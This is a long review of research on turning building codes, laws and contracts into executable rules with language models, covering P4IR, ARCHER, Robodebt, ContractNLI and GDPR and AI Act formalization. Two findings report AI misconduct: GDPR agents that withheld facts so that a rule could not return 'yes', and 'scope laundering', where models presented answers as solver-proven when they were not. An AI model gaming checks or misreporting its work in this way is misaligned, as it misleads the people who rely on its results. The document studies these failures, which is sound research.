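The prompt contained about 30 clauses with their hand-written translations. Randomly chosen examples gave F1 scores between 53.5% and 60.6%, while examples whose wording resembled the new clause raised the score to 70.3%. (F1 combines the share of the model's output that matches the reference rule with the share of the reference that the model reproduced.) Letting the model choose among three of its own translations raised the score to 72.0%. Always choosing the best of the three would have raised it to 75.4%.

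An F1 score of 70% measures how closely the rules matched the reference translations, not how many of them were right. One clause requires the top of a drain's water seal to be no more than 600 mm below the top of the drain's dish. GPT-3.5 reversed the comparison, requiring at least 600 mm, and its rule still scored 57.8%. Another clause exempts certain waste pipes from needing vents. Fuchs and colleagues considered the model's differently worded translation a reasonable alternative that could lead to the same outcome, but it scored only 37.1%.

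### P4IR: training a model to write code skeletons

In June 2026, *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* introduced P4IR, which trains a small model specifically for this task. The data came from a project in Singapore that had already written and tested Python checks for the country's fire, sewerage and drainage codes. The researchers removed the working code from each function and kept only the names, inputs and nesting. The result is a code skeleton. For clause 7.2, one might look like this (invented):

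```
class DoorData:
    def GetClearWidth(door): pass
    def IsWithinDwelling(door): pass
def GetPeopleServed(door): pass
def CheckRule(model): pass
```

In Python, `pass` is an instruction to do nothing. The skeleton contains neither of the two widths and no comparison between a door and its limit. A checker that required 85 mm, or one that failed every door that was wide enough, could have the same skeleton, so even a perfect match with the reference wouldn't show that the finished check gives correct results. The researchers chose skeletons because the working details are long and specific to each rule, and a model would be more likely to invent them. Experts and programmers are supposed to add those details afterward.

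The dataset had 732 pairs of clauses and skeletons, with 664 for training and 68 for testing. In the first stage, Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the reference skeletons. This is supervised fine-tuning. For a clause *q* and a reference skeleton made up of word fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimizes the average of

> −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

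where π is the probability the model gives to the next correct fragment.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 skeletons for the same clause, and a formula scores each one. The main part of the score is Jaccard similarity, which compares the set of classes and functions in the reference (*S*) with the set in the model's output (*Ŝ*), including where each one is nested:

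> R(structure) = |*S* ∩ *Ŝ*| / |*S* ∪ *Ŝ*|

If each set has three items and they share two, the union has four items and the reward is 2/4, or 0.5. A function with the right purpose but a different name counts as both a missing function and an extra one. There are also two penalties:

> R(syntax) = −1 if the output is not valid Python, otherwise 0
>
> R(length) = −3 if the output is under 100 fragments long and differs from the reference length by more than 25, otherwise 0

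Without the penalties, training broke down after about 1,000 steps, and the model produced invalid code or a single empty function.

The training method, called GRPO, then compares each skeleton's total reward *r*ᵢ with those of the other 15:

> *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes skeletons with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its fine-tuned version. This only works if the 16 skeletons differ. After 12 or 14 rounds of fine-tuning, the model wrote nearly the same skeleton every time, and reinforcement learning barely helped. It helped most when the model had been fine-tuned for 8 to 10 rounds.

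The paper measures progress in two ways. Tree edit distance counts how many classes and functions someone would have to add, delete or rename to match the reference. After 10 rounds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reduced it from 29.24 to 23.00, or by 21.3%. Token-level Levenshtein distance, which counts edits to word fragments, fell from 602 to 355, or by 41.0%. These are the largest reductions, and each compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The best model trained with fine-tuning alone reached a tree edit distance of 24.38 after 12 rounds, while the best model trained with both stages reached 22.24, about 9% lower.

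An average of 22 edits per skeleton is still a lot of correction. The number of classes and functions that weren't in the reference fell on average from 21.6 to 18.6, although some of these may have been sensible alternatives. Some test clauses also shared their text or reference skeleton with training examples, so the scores may be worse on an unfamiliar building code.

P4IR's output was closer to the references than that of five much larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were given one or two similar examples in their prompts. The gap was small on tree edit distance, where the best of the five, GLM-4.7, scored 23.68. It was larger on Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity), where P4IR scored 0.71 and the others scored 0.87 to 0.96. The references use names from one project, such as `UTParser`, that a model not trained on that project is unlikely to produce. Human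 experts writing rules for the same text differ by about 0.63 on a related measure. The comparison therefore shows that P4IR learned this project's conventions, but not that it understands building codes better than the larger models.

### ARCHER: testing the code on building models

The P4IR paper suggests that future training could reward checks that give the right results on building models. ARCHER, which Anand and colleagues at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in July 2026, uses this kind of feedback to revise code, though not to train a model. It also produces complete programs instead of skeletons.

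Experts first write a "rule interpretation", a plain-language flow chart of the requirement. The flow chart for parking lots exempts lots on level 1 and above. It also sends a person any lot that measures 10 m or more in either direction, because a lot that size is probably a modeling error. Neither provision appears in the one-sentence rule about 2.4 m and 4.8 m. The experts also label the relevant parts of a building model with the correct results.

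Three model agents then do the programming. A planner outlines the code, a generator writes it, and an evaluator runs it on the labeled building and explains what to fix. They repeat this for up to 30 rounds, with at most two changes of plan, and stop early if the code's results match every label. An ordinary program controls the order of these steps.

The ten requirements, derived from real codes of practice, cover subjects such as parking, staircase width, door height, sewer connections and fire-escape routes. Each has one building model for development and another for testing. The development models contain 245 labeled elements in total, and the test models contain 270. The test models include unusual cases, such as a parking lot 5.05 m long on a 25-degree slope. It appears only about 4.6 m long from above, so a program that measures the plan view will wrongly fail it.

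The accuracy measure also penalizes omissions:

> accuracy = elements with the same label from program and expert / elements labeled by either one

If an expert labels four lots and the program gives three of them the same label but leaves out the fourth, the score is 0.75. The table gives the results on the test buildings, averaged over the ten requirements.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest score on one requirement | Average model cost per requirement |
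|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.976 | 0.857 (door height) | $4.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.954 | 0.852 (parking lot size) | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.914 | 0.744 (fire-escape routes) | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed | 0.556 | 0.042 (sewer connections) | $0.56 |

The four models averaged 0.468 when a single agent wrote the code without access to the labeled building, and 0.850 with ARCHER. The three-agent design was least necessary for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.947 as a single agent that could see its test results. The same feedback lowered the scores of the two open-weight models unless ARCHER divided the work. As single agents, DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 0.663 to 0.573 and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.475 to 0.172.

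These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The paper's algorithm scores the last version of each program, but its results section refers to the best-scoring version, and one formula selects the version that agrees most with the test labels. If the researchers used that formula, they used the same labels to choose each program and to score it. The samples are also small. GPT-5.5's lowest score, on door height, comes from a test with seven doors, including an arched one that the program should have referred to a person. The measure also gives a needless alert the same weight as passing a door that is too low.

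A program can also score highly and still have an undetected weakness. The motorcycle program measures each lot from above, so a 2.6 m lot on a 25-degree slope would appear about 2.36 m long and fail the 2.5 m minimum. The unusual cases in that requirement's test concerned the shape of the space around a lot, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer could find it by reading the almost 400 lines of code, but a building expert who can't program would have to rely on the flow chart and the results.

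ARCHER is the strongest evidence here that models can write working building checks, but it leaves much of the interpretation to experts. For clause 7.2, an expert would have decided what counts as a dwelling and which doors to refer to a person before the model wrote any code. The reported costs leave out the time experts spend on the flow charts and labels. ARCHER also handles each requirement separately, so its program for door widths would miss an exemption in another clause unless the expert had included it in the flow chart.

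## Errors in formalized legal rules

A silent error is a mistranslation that gives no warning and looks plausible. For example, a building check that omits an exemption still runs and produces a normal-looking list of results. Crashes are easier to deal with because they are visible. There are many examples of silent errors in translations of laws and contracts, including some that don't involve language models.

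### The British Nationality Act in logic

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. It covers about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and they estimate the complete program at about 500 rules. They used a form of logic from Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. The Act's first clause becomes roughly this:

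```
person P becomes a British citizen at birth if
    P's birthplace is in the UK, and
    the Act was in force on that day, and
    a parent of P was then a citizen or settled in the UK
```

To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backward from the conclusion to the conditions. It looks up what it can, asks the user for the rest and can display the chain of rules behind its answer. The program showed that a computer could apply a long statute, and that its rules could follow the statute's wording closely enough for a reader to compare the two.

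Conditions were favorable because the Act was largely self-contained and no court decisions had yet complicated it. Sergot and colleagues tested the program on only a limited number of cases and never meant it to become a working system.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" leaves the Act's vague terms to human judgment. The Act uses "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them, so the program gives conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The program also has no rules for deciding whether to extend a twelve-month limit to six years, which the Secretary of State may do in special circumstances. It has one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to extend the limit.

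The precise parts also caused trouble, because later sections changed what earlier ones meant. At first, the rules only needed to record that one person was another's parent. But one later section counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and another allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. The rules therefore had to attach a date to parenthood, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error. No method can prove that the rules match the law as rigorously as a program can prove what follows from them.

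One provision shows how a natural-looking translation can reverse a law. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, an approach known as negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, since an exception that nobody can establish shouldn't apply. For the abandoned infant, it can go wrong as follows:

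1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program can't prove that either of them qualifies.
2. It concludes that neither parent qualifies.
3. It treats this conclusion as proof of "the contrary" and doesn't grant citizenship.

Under the British Nationality Act, an infant with unknown parents should be a citizen, but a faulty formalization of the rule would deny the infant citizenship. Sergot and colleagues avoided this error by having their program consider denying citizenship only after someone has identified both parents, and then ask the user whether the parents qualified. The faulty version is valid Prolog, so only a reader who knew the provision's purpose would notice the problem.

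### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from about 2015 to 2019 and used automated calculations, not a language model, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* identifies the scheme's basic conflict with the law. The legislation bases each fortnight's payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, but Robodebt often used average earnings.

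The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the scheme assessed people's income. The department responsible compared each person's income in tax records with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or accepted the tax figure, the system divided the income evenly over a period, often the one the employer had given. That period didn't always match the time the person had worked.

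Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work for the next 13 and claims a benefit. The employer's record wrongly gives the whole year as the period of employment, so the system spreads the A$26,000 total evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Suppose also that the benefit, invented for this example, is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$400, until it reaches zero.

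| | Actual income | Correct payment | Averaged income | Payment based on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$200 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$200 |

The person correctly received A$500 in each fortnight out of work. The system calculates that A$200 was due, so it finds an overpayment of A$300 in each of those 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$3,900, although the person owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be another A$390.

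The arithmetic in robodebt's income averaging is correct, and the method would be harmless if the benefit depended on annual income. It most harms people with irregular work. Students are particularly exposed because, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out, the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

According to the Royal Commission, the results of an earlier pilot had implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

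Robodebt's error lay in the scheme's design, not in a programming slip. Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Staff had also examined the files and could ask employers for details. The new scheme largely removed those checks and made averaging the default. Nothing in the program's output revealed the error, but critics inside and outside the department objected, and the Royal Commission found that officials had dishonestly concealed the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

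One of the commission's 57 recommendations is that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. This could have helped, because averaging is easy to recognize in a written rule. The budget proposal that went to ministers didn't explicitly mention averaging and described the method of calculating overpayments as unchanged.

The correct rule is also harder to program than the example suggests. For youth allowance, income counts in the fortnight in which it is "first earned, derived or received". Sometimes an official knows when a payment arrived but not when the person did the work. The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* describes one recipient's argument that such income couldn't count at all. The High Court of Australia rejected this argument in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department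 of Social Services* (2026), holding that the official must use the earliest fortnight in which the evidence shows the person earned, derived or received the money. If the only evidence is a bank deposit in mid-March, the income counts in that fortnight. A programmer writing the rule in 2015, before this decision, would have had to guess how to treat such income.

A program can also stop matching the law when the law changes. In 2022, Australia began requiring officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how automatic cancellations continued without this step, affecting 964 people. The department paused cancellations in July 2024.

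### Contracts under strict logic

Other errors arise because a formalization lacks an assumption that readers supply without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. (They are not the team that planted errors in Chinese standards.) Each example pairs a contract passage, *P*, with a claim about it, *H*. The original dataset, ContractNLI, labels the claims as people would ordinarily interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabeled them by strict logic:

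- **Entailment:** *P* and "not *H*" can't both be true, so the claim follows from the passage.
- **Contradiction:** *P* and *H* can't both be true.
- **Neutral:** everything else, including claims that would follow only with an extra assumption.

Relabeling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. The paper reports 400 relabeled examples, but its totals add up to 500, so the share that changed was between 22% and 27%. Wang and colleagues then added reworded claims that needed no unstated assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples.

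People also found the strict labels difficult to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, with a kappa of 0.627, and most disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. A logician settled these cases.

Five models then classified the claims in four ways. In the first two, the model answered directly, following either the annotators' guidelines or the longer prompt used for formal reasoning. In the other two, the model translated the passage and claim into logic, and either the model or the solver Z3 worked out the answer from that translation. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

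| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, longer prompt | Logic, model answers | Logic, Z3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Writing the logic first helped three of the five models, including Claude, which improved a great deal. The longer prompt without the logic made all five worse. None of the five was among the strongest models available by late 2026, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores.

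When models answered directly, they mostly erred by accepting claims that the text didn't strictly support. When they used Z3, the common error for most models was failing to recognize claims that the text did support. With DeepSeek's translations, Z3 classified 21.5% of all examples as neutral when they were labeled entailment, and only 1.1% as entailment when they were labeled neutral.

Wang and colleagues name three kinds of failure. In the first, "scope laundering", the model reports that a claim follows or conflicts, as if a solver had established it, but Z3 returns neutral when someone runs the code. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if its invalid programs are excluded. The paper describes the models' task both as reasoning over the logic and as running the solver, so it is unclear whether they could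 run Z3. If they couldn't, they were predicting its output and often getting it wrong. Either way, a user who sees a formula beside the answer may wrongly assume that the answer came from the formula.

In the second, opposite failure, Z3 correctly finds an entailment or contradiction, but the model misses a constraint already in the logic. For instance, a formula stating that the recipient may keep no copy rules out keeping any particular copy, even though it doesn't name one. Such cases were much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.4% for Claude.

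The third kind of error is faulty code. Models mixed up data types, misplaced variables or combined two programming notations. After three attempts at repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still invalid, compared with none of Claude's. Invalid programs count as wrong answers, so they explain much of the drop in DeepSeek's score. Excluding invalid programs would raise its accuracy with Z3 from 45% to about 59%.

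The comparison is least certain for Claude, the best performer. The paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with Z3 adds up to 12%, but an accuracy of 74.5% implies an error rate of 25.5%. If the 12% figure is right, Claude was more accurate with Z3 than without it, and the finding that models do better without the solver doesn't hold for Claude.

### When an obvious inference comes back as "not settled"

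One agreement covers information regardless of the "way or form" in which someone discloses or records it. A lawyer would conclude that it covers spoken information. Wang and colleagues label this claim neutral. A simplified formalization shows why Z3 would agree:

```
Contract:      for every x, DisclosedInSomeForm(x) → Confidential(x)
Claim:         for every x, DisclosedBySpeaking(x) → Confidential(x)
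Missing link:  for every x, DisclosedBySpeaking(x) → DisclosedInSomeForm(x)
```

Z3 treats names like `DisclosedBySpeaking` as arbitrary labels, so the claim doesn't follow until someone adds the third line. Without that line, information could count as disclosed by speaking but not as disclosed "in some form".

The label looks too strict in this case. The missing link is part of what the words mean, so a formalization that omits it is incomplete. The annotation guidelines rely on word meanings elsewhere, for example when they treat "shall not disclose" as entailing "is prohibited from disclosing". It is hard to see why a reader may rely on that entailment but not on the fact that speaking is a way to disclose something.

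Another example supports the stricter approach. A contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those "stated in the Agreement". The right answer is "neutral", because the parties may have set the purpose in an email, in which case the claim could be false. A lawyer who found the inference obvious because the wording is similar would be assuming that the agreement states the purpose, which it might not.

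The same result can come from an incomplete formalization or a real gap in the text, depending on what is missing. The formalization should include facts about the meaning of words, but facts about the parties or the rest of the document need evidence. The annotators' disagreements suggest that many cases fall between the two, so differences of a few points in the accuracy table deserve little weight.

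For a system that applies rules, an unnecessary answer of "not settled" is usually the less harmful error, because a person can see it and supply the missing assumption. But a reviewer who gets hundreds of trivial questions may stop reading them carefully. Wang and colleagues propose that a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle the answer, so that a lawyer only has to consider those. For the spoken information, the lawyer would have one easy question to answer. They haven't yet tested this with lawyers.

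### Code that runs and encodes the wrong rule

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes how easily a careful person can accept a silent error. Wiles gave a January 2024 version of GPT-4 four short rules to translate into code, ran the results and asked for corrections. Three of the four final translations were wrong, which he noticed only later, while preparing the paper.

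The first rule was that anyone who isn't wearing a tie, or who is blond, ought to leave the room. GPT-4 represented the rule well, but the function that applied it always returned "true". Three of its four test cases were people who should leave, so most of the results looked right. The fourth was Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond, and the function wrongly returned "true" for her too. Wiles then asked about a blond man without a tie and got the correct answer, which made the program look more reliable than it was.

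Another rule required a secretary to record whatever the secretary's manager had a duty to do. After three attempts, GPT-4 produced code that checked whether a task was on a list but not whose task it was. One test concerned Dave, who wasn't a manager. GPT-4 wrote in a code comment that the expected result was "no obligation", but the program reported an obligation.

The third error was in the code for a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The code used live orbital data, but its distance function measured along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would return zero for a satellite 400 km directly above the station.

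The code for the remaining rule, "Every man is obliged to run", gave the right result in its test, but it assumed that any name the user entered belonged to a man. GPT-4 also invented a function in a warm-up example. That mistake was easy to find because the code didn't run.

This was one old model in a single session, with Wiles as the only judge, so three errors in four isn't an estimate of how often current models fail. The session does show that running the code and looking over the output may not be enough. The tests have to include cases where a wrong rule and the right rule give different results. For clause 7.2, a program that passes every door will seem correct when tested on three doors that are wide enough. Testing it on an 840 mm office door would reveal the error, if someone compares the result with the expected one.

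Tests can contain errors as well. In a second example, about a robot guard dog, Wiles's own tests failed even though the rules had given correct results. This wasted some time, but the failures made the problem noticeable.

### Choices of abstraction in the GDPR

Better tests can catch a program that ignores one of its inputs, but they help less when the rule omits a distinction the law depends on. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the failures they found to such choices of abstraction rather than faulty logic. In their system for formalizing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, one model agent writes a short scenario with a yes-or-no question, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts. An ordinary program then applies the rule to the facts.

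The method worked well for the right to data portability, which lets people obtain their data in a form they can take to another company. In one scenario, a fitness app customer asks for her data and the company offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The rule has four conditions: she has made a request, the data are about her, the company processes them under a contract or with her consent, and the processing is automated. The only exception is for harm to other people's rights. The program correctly determined that she had the right, because the rule separated whether she had it from whether the company had respected it.

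In a similar scenario, the agent made proof of identity a condition of the right. A company needs to know who is asking before it hands over personal data, but this check is a step in carrying out the request, and the right exists without it. If the check is incomplete, the program wrongly concludes that the person has no right to the data.

A more serious error concerned a manufacturer that hired an outside provider to assess its workers' health. The GDPR allows health professionals to process medical data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department also wanted the workers' anxiety scores and medication records for planning. The agent wrote its rule for the health program as a whole, so the rule extended the provider's exception to the employer and wrongly allowed it to use the data. A correct rule must distinguish between cases by who is processing the data and why. Robodebt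 had a comparable flaw, because it calculated over a longer period when the law required a separate calculation for each fortnight.

An agent can apply a correct rule to the wrong facts. In one scenario, the question was whether a company could start using a pre-ticked consent box, but the agent extracted facts about the existing design, in which the box was unticked. Those facts could make an unlawful change look lawful. Nguyen and colleagues also saw agents manipulate the process. When the expected answer was "no", an agent might extract no facts so that the rule couldn't produce a "yes".

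Negation also caused errors here. Some rules required explicit proof that each exception did not apply, such as a fact stating that nobody's vital interests were at stake. In legal reasoning, an exception is normally presumed not to apply until someone shows that it does. This mistake is the reverse of the risk in the abandoned infant example, where the program might treat missing information as proof.

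Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurred, so their conclusion about abstraction rests on their reading of the cases. The six annotators each reviewed different samples, so only one person reviewed each sample before a legal expert checked the annotators' work. The 120 samples they reviewed were the clearest of 400 that had passed the automated checks, so harder cases may fail in other ways. Some provisions also have no single agreed formalization. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found that different models' versions of the same EU provisions often disagreed, sometimes along the same lines as legal commentators.

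The automated checks were also lenient. Four more agents scored each sample out of 100, and a sample passed if its average score was above 70. As in De Jure, the average could hide a serious error, and a sample could pass even if it scored zero for legal accuracy.

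## Ambiguous clauses and terms that need judgment

Officials could have found the right answer on robodebt by reading the legislation, but other clauses leave the answer open. Anyone who translates such a clause into a single rule makes a decision that the standard's drafters didn't make, or at least didn't write down. The doubt can come from the clause's grammar, a word with no sharp boundary, or a case the drafters didn't foresee.

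Vernie and Grabmair invented a short provision to show how grammar can make a rule ambiguous. It requires a company to delete personal data if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure. The list has no "and" or "or". Suppose the period for a hospital's records ended last month and the patient hasn't requested anything. If either condition is enough, the hospital has to delete the records, and if both are necessary, it may keep them. Readers who agree on the meaning of every word can still disagree about the result, which the drafter could prevent by adding "and" or "or" between the conditions.

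An open-textured term, such as "adequate", is harder to fix. If clause 7.2 required "adequate" width instead of a number, a 500 mm door serving 60 people would clearly fail and a 2 m door would clearly pass, but competent engineers could disagree about 840 mm. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* traces the idea to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that all language is open-textured, and to H. L. A. Hart, who applied it to law.

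Even a precise clause can be ambiguous in a case that its drafters didn't foresee. Clause 7.2 defines clear width as the width "with the door fully open". A motorized door might open to 800 mm in daily use and to 1,100 mm when the fire alarm sounds. The definition was clear for hinged doors, but it doesn't settle which of these two positions counts as fully open.

These sources of doubt can overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses a 1951 English case about a man who fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind a tractor. The law prohibited any "vehicle" without pneumatic tires. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, partly because iron wheels damage roads, so its decision relied on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. A program with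 a list of vehicles would have reached the magistrates' result without indicating that the question was open.

Zhang, Ma and Nisbet (2023), in *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*, studied guidance for healthcare buildings and found that regulators had intended some of the ambiguity. The rest came from the use of language, from knowledge that experts take for granted, and from the needs of automated checking. They report that existing systems leave 53% of building requirements to manual checking, mainly because of ambiguity. If a regulator wrote "adequate" so that designers could adapt to each site, a translator who replaces it with 850 mm changes the standard.

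Vague wording also affects human readers. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a Dutch study in which general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Vague recommendations may cover harder cases, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

A program can help find ambiguous clauses. In *Using machine learning for automated detection of ambiguity in building requirements*, Zhang and Ma trained a classifier that caught 99.0% of the ambiguous clauses in its test. About 29% of the clauses it flagged weren't ambiguous, which is tolerable if a person reviews them. But a flag doesn't show what the competing readings are or which buildings they affect.

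### Comparing nine versions of the same law

Vernie and Grabmair's method finds the cases on which two readings give different results. They applied it to ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the GDPR and the AI Act, in five steps:

1. Nine models each write a decision tree for the provision. The top of the tree is a legal result, such as "AI practice is prohibited". The lowest branches are facts that can be true or false, and "and", "or" and "not" connect them.
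2. Another model call, to Claude Opus 4.6, groups the parts of the nine trees that represent the same legal concept.
3. For each pair of trees, a program finds the most detailed concepts that both contain and treats them as yes-or-no inputs.
4. A solver finds every combination of inputs on which the two trees disagree. It reduces these to minimal patterns, called edge cases.
5. Claude turns selected edge cases into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

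In the data retention example, let *b* mean that the hospital has a legal basis for holding the records, *p* that the retention period has expired and *e* that the patient has requested erasure. The two versions are:

> Either condition is enough: may keep = *b* and not (*p* or *e*)
>
> Both conditions are necessary: may keep = *b* and not (*p* and *e*)

They disagree when *b* is true and exactly one of *p* and *e* is true. The solver therefore returns two edge cases, one where the period has expired with no request and one where a request is made before the period expires.

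One of the example trees also lists two ways to make an erasure request. The comparison leaves these out because the other tree has no such detail. Vernie and Grabmair use "coverage" to mean the share of the trees that a comparison includes. This comparison includes all five parts of the smaller tree and five of the seven parts of the larger one, so the combined coverage is √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85.

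The nine models produced 90 trees, which form 360 pairs. When coverage was under 0.2, 97% of pairs gave the same results on every shared input, but only because there was so little on which they could differ. Vernie and Grabmair therefore concentrated on the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4, of which only about half were equivalent. Pairs that differed had between 1 and 58,283 edge cases each.

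Trees that shared more structure still disagreed about as much. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of edge cases was +0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more coverage always went with fewer edge cases. Even in the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, only 42% were equivalent. The retention example shows why, since its two trees share five concepts and differ in one connecting word. This is also why P4IR's structural reward can't show whether a rule gives the right results.

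The number of edge cases is a poor guide to how much a disagreement matters. A pair could have thousands of edge cases that almost never occur, while the two edge cases in the retention example could affect most of a hospital's old records. The results also depend on the grouping in step 2. Claude grouped the concepts fairly consistently when the researchers repeated the step, but they had no reference to check its accuracy against. They also noticed that it missed some concepts it should have matched.

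Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees disagreed with other models' trees in 71% of pairs, compared with 32% for Qwen 3.5. These rates don't rank the models by quality, because a model that disagrees with all the others may be right. Each model wrote only one tree per provision, so a second attempt might have changed these figures.

### Police, biometric data and the AI Act

One disagreement was over Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, which bans systems that categorize individual people from biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions or certain other characteristics. The article makes exceptions for "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the law enforcement exception also requires the data to be lawfully acquired.

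Let *L* mean that the use is for law enforcement and *A* that the data were lawfully acquired. In simplified form, the models' two readings are:

> Law enforcement is enough: prohibited when not *L*
>
> Lawful data are also necessary: prohibited when not (*L* and *A*)

The two readings differ only when *L* is true and *A* is false. Both prohibit the system when *L* is false and allow it when *L* and *A* are both true.

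The story for this edge case involved an invented company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces. The trees from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it. DeepSeek's tree didn't contain the relevant choice, so the result was a 4–4 split.

Vernie and Grabmair note that commentators also disagree about this exception. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat lawful acquisition as the condition and law enforcement as one example of a permitted use. They cite recital 30, in the Act's introductory text, which supports this reading. In AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, a group of civil society organizations argues that the exception applies only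 to law enforcement. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

The table adds the Commission's reading to the models' two readings. It assumes that the system would otherwise fall under the ban and that its use is a kind of labeling, filtering or categorizing that the exception could cover.

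| Law enforcement (*L*) | Lawful data (*A*) | *L* is enough | *L* and *A* are necessary | Commission: *A* is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| No | Yes | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| No | No | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The public dispute is mainly about lawful data used outside law enforcement, for example when a company labels photos to check that its training data represent all ethnic groups. The Commission would allow this, but AlgorithmWatch's reading would not. The police story belongs in a different row of the table, where the Commission's reading would prohibit the system, as the four models did.

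The full trees may differ on both rows. According to Vernie and Grabmair's diagram, Claude's tree applies the exception only if all its conditions are met, while Gemini's applies it if any one is. If those conditions are law enforcement and the labeling of lawful data, then by the Commission's reading, Claude's tree would wrongly prohibit the company's check and Gemini's would wrongly allow the police system.

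The models may have disagreed partly because they lacked information. Vernie and Grabmair gave them only the provision, without recitals, guidelines or court decisions. A lawyer would normally consult recital 30, and including it in the prompt might have reduced the disagreement.

The story also doesn't match the edge case exactly. It mentions that the system isn't used to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, but not that the police obtained their data unlawfully. A lawyer who assumed that the data were lawful would be judging a different case from the one the solver found. Vernie and Grabmair didn't test how accurately the stories reflect the edge cases.

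### A mistake that two models shared

Some disagreements come from a plain error in one tree. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties didn't negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence it. A seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it.

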